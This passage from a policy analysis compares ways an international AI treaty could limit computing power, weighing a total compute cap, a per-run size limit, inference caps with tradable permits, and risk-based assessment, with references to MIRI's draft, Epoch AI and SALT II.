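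China might still oppose the size limit. If models trained before the treaty remained legal, as in MIRI's draft, the United States would keep its largest ones and China could never train models to match them. Chinese leaders might want the right to a run above the limit even if they had no immediate plan to carry one out. Similarly, American critics of SALT II objected that only the Soviet Union could have heavy missiles, although the United States had no plans to build any.

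Companies would have their own reasons to want freedom to mix. A developer can improve a model's answers by training it for longer or by using more compute for each answer, and which is cheaper depends on how many customers it has. Epoch AI's analysis of this trade-off suggests devoting similar amounts of compute to training and inference. A ceiling on training would push companies toward inference, whether or not that made their models safer.

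### A total, a run limit or both

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by several of the researchers behind the pacing proposals, comes closest to a total with no sublimits. In the passage that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes, countries cap their production of computing power and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and let companies trade them. A total is the easiest limit to verify, because chips and buildings are physical. It limits the number of AI copies and the speed of a breakout, and nobody has to decide whether a job is training, research or use.

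A total of 125 units with no limit on individual runs would also let a party put everything into one run of 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the largest run of 2025. If companies could trade permits, one of them might buy enough for such a run. A low enough total would prevent this, since no run can exceed the total. But keeping every run below 5 units would require a total of 5 units a year, or 4,000 chips, so the party would lose 96 percent of its computing to restrict a small part of it.

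A run limit alone applies directly to the most capable models and leaves hospitals, offices and other users with the AI they already have. But Scher and colleagues, who chose this approach, also had to propose restricting AI research, because better algorithms would otherwise allow more capable models to be trained within the same limit each year. Even with those restrictions, a run limit would leave a large stock of chips ready for a breakout.

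People who want to limit AI for other reasons would choose different inner limits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) focuses on energy use and the cost of competing against large companies. It proposes capping inference, letting companies trade their allowances and leaving training uncapped. Under this plan, Party B would have to cut back, and Party A could train as many large models as it liked.

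Limiting both total compute and the largest runs covers more dangers, but each added limit needs a counting rule that the parties can dispute. Lifland and colleagues have a deeper objection to fixed shares of compute, which is that they expect such limits to gain most of their time while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time is least useful. They would prefer independent assessors to estimate the risk of each company's work and the government to set a maximum, perhaps a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would reward companies for using safer methods, which a FLOP limit can't do. They concede that it depends on competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies. Two rival governments would also find it very hard to agree on whose estimate to believe.

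Negotiators who wanted a simpler treaty could start with a limit on total compute and a limit on the size of any single run. The total is the easiest to check, the size limit deals with the most capable models, and each makes up for the other's worst weakness. The ceiling on training compute would be worth adding if auditors could tell research from the use of models, because it slows the progress that weakens the size limit. The ceiling on combined compute for large runs would be the easiest to give up, because developers already use only a small share of their compute on such runs, and distillation would let them produce more good models without using any of that share.
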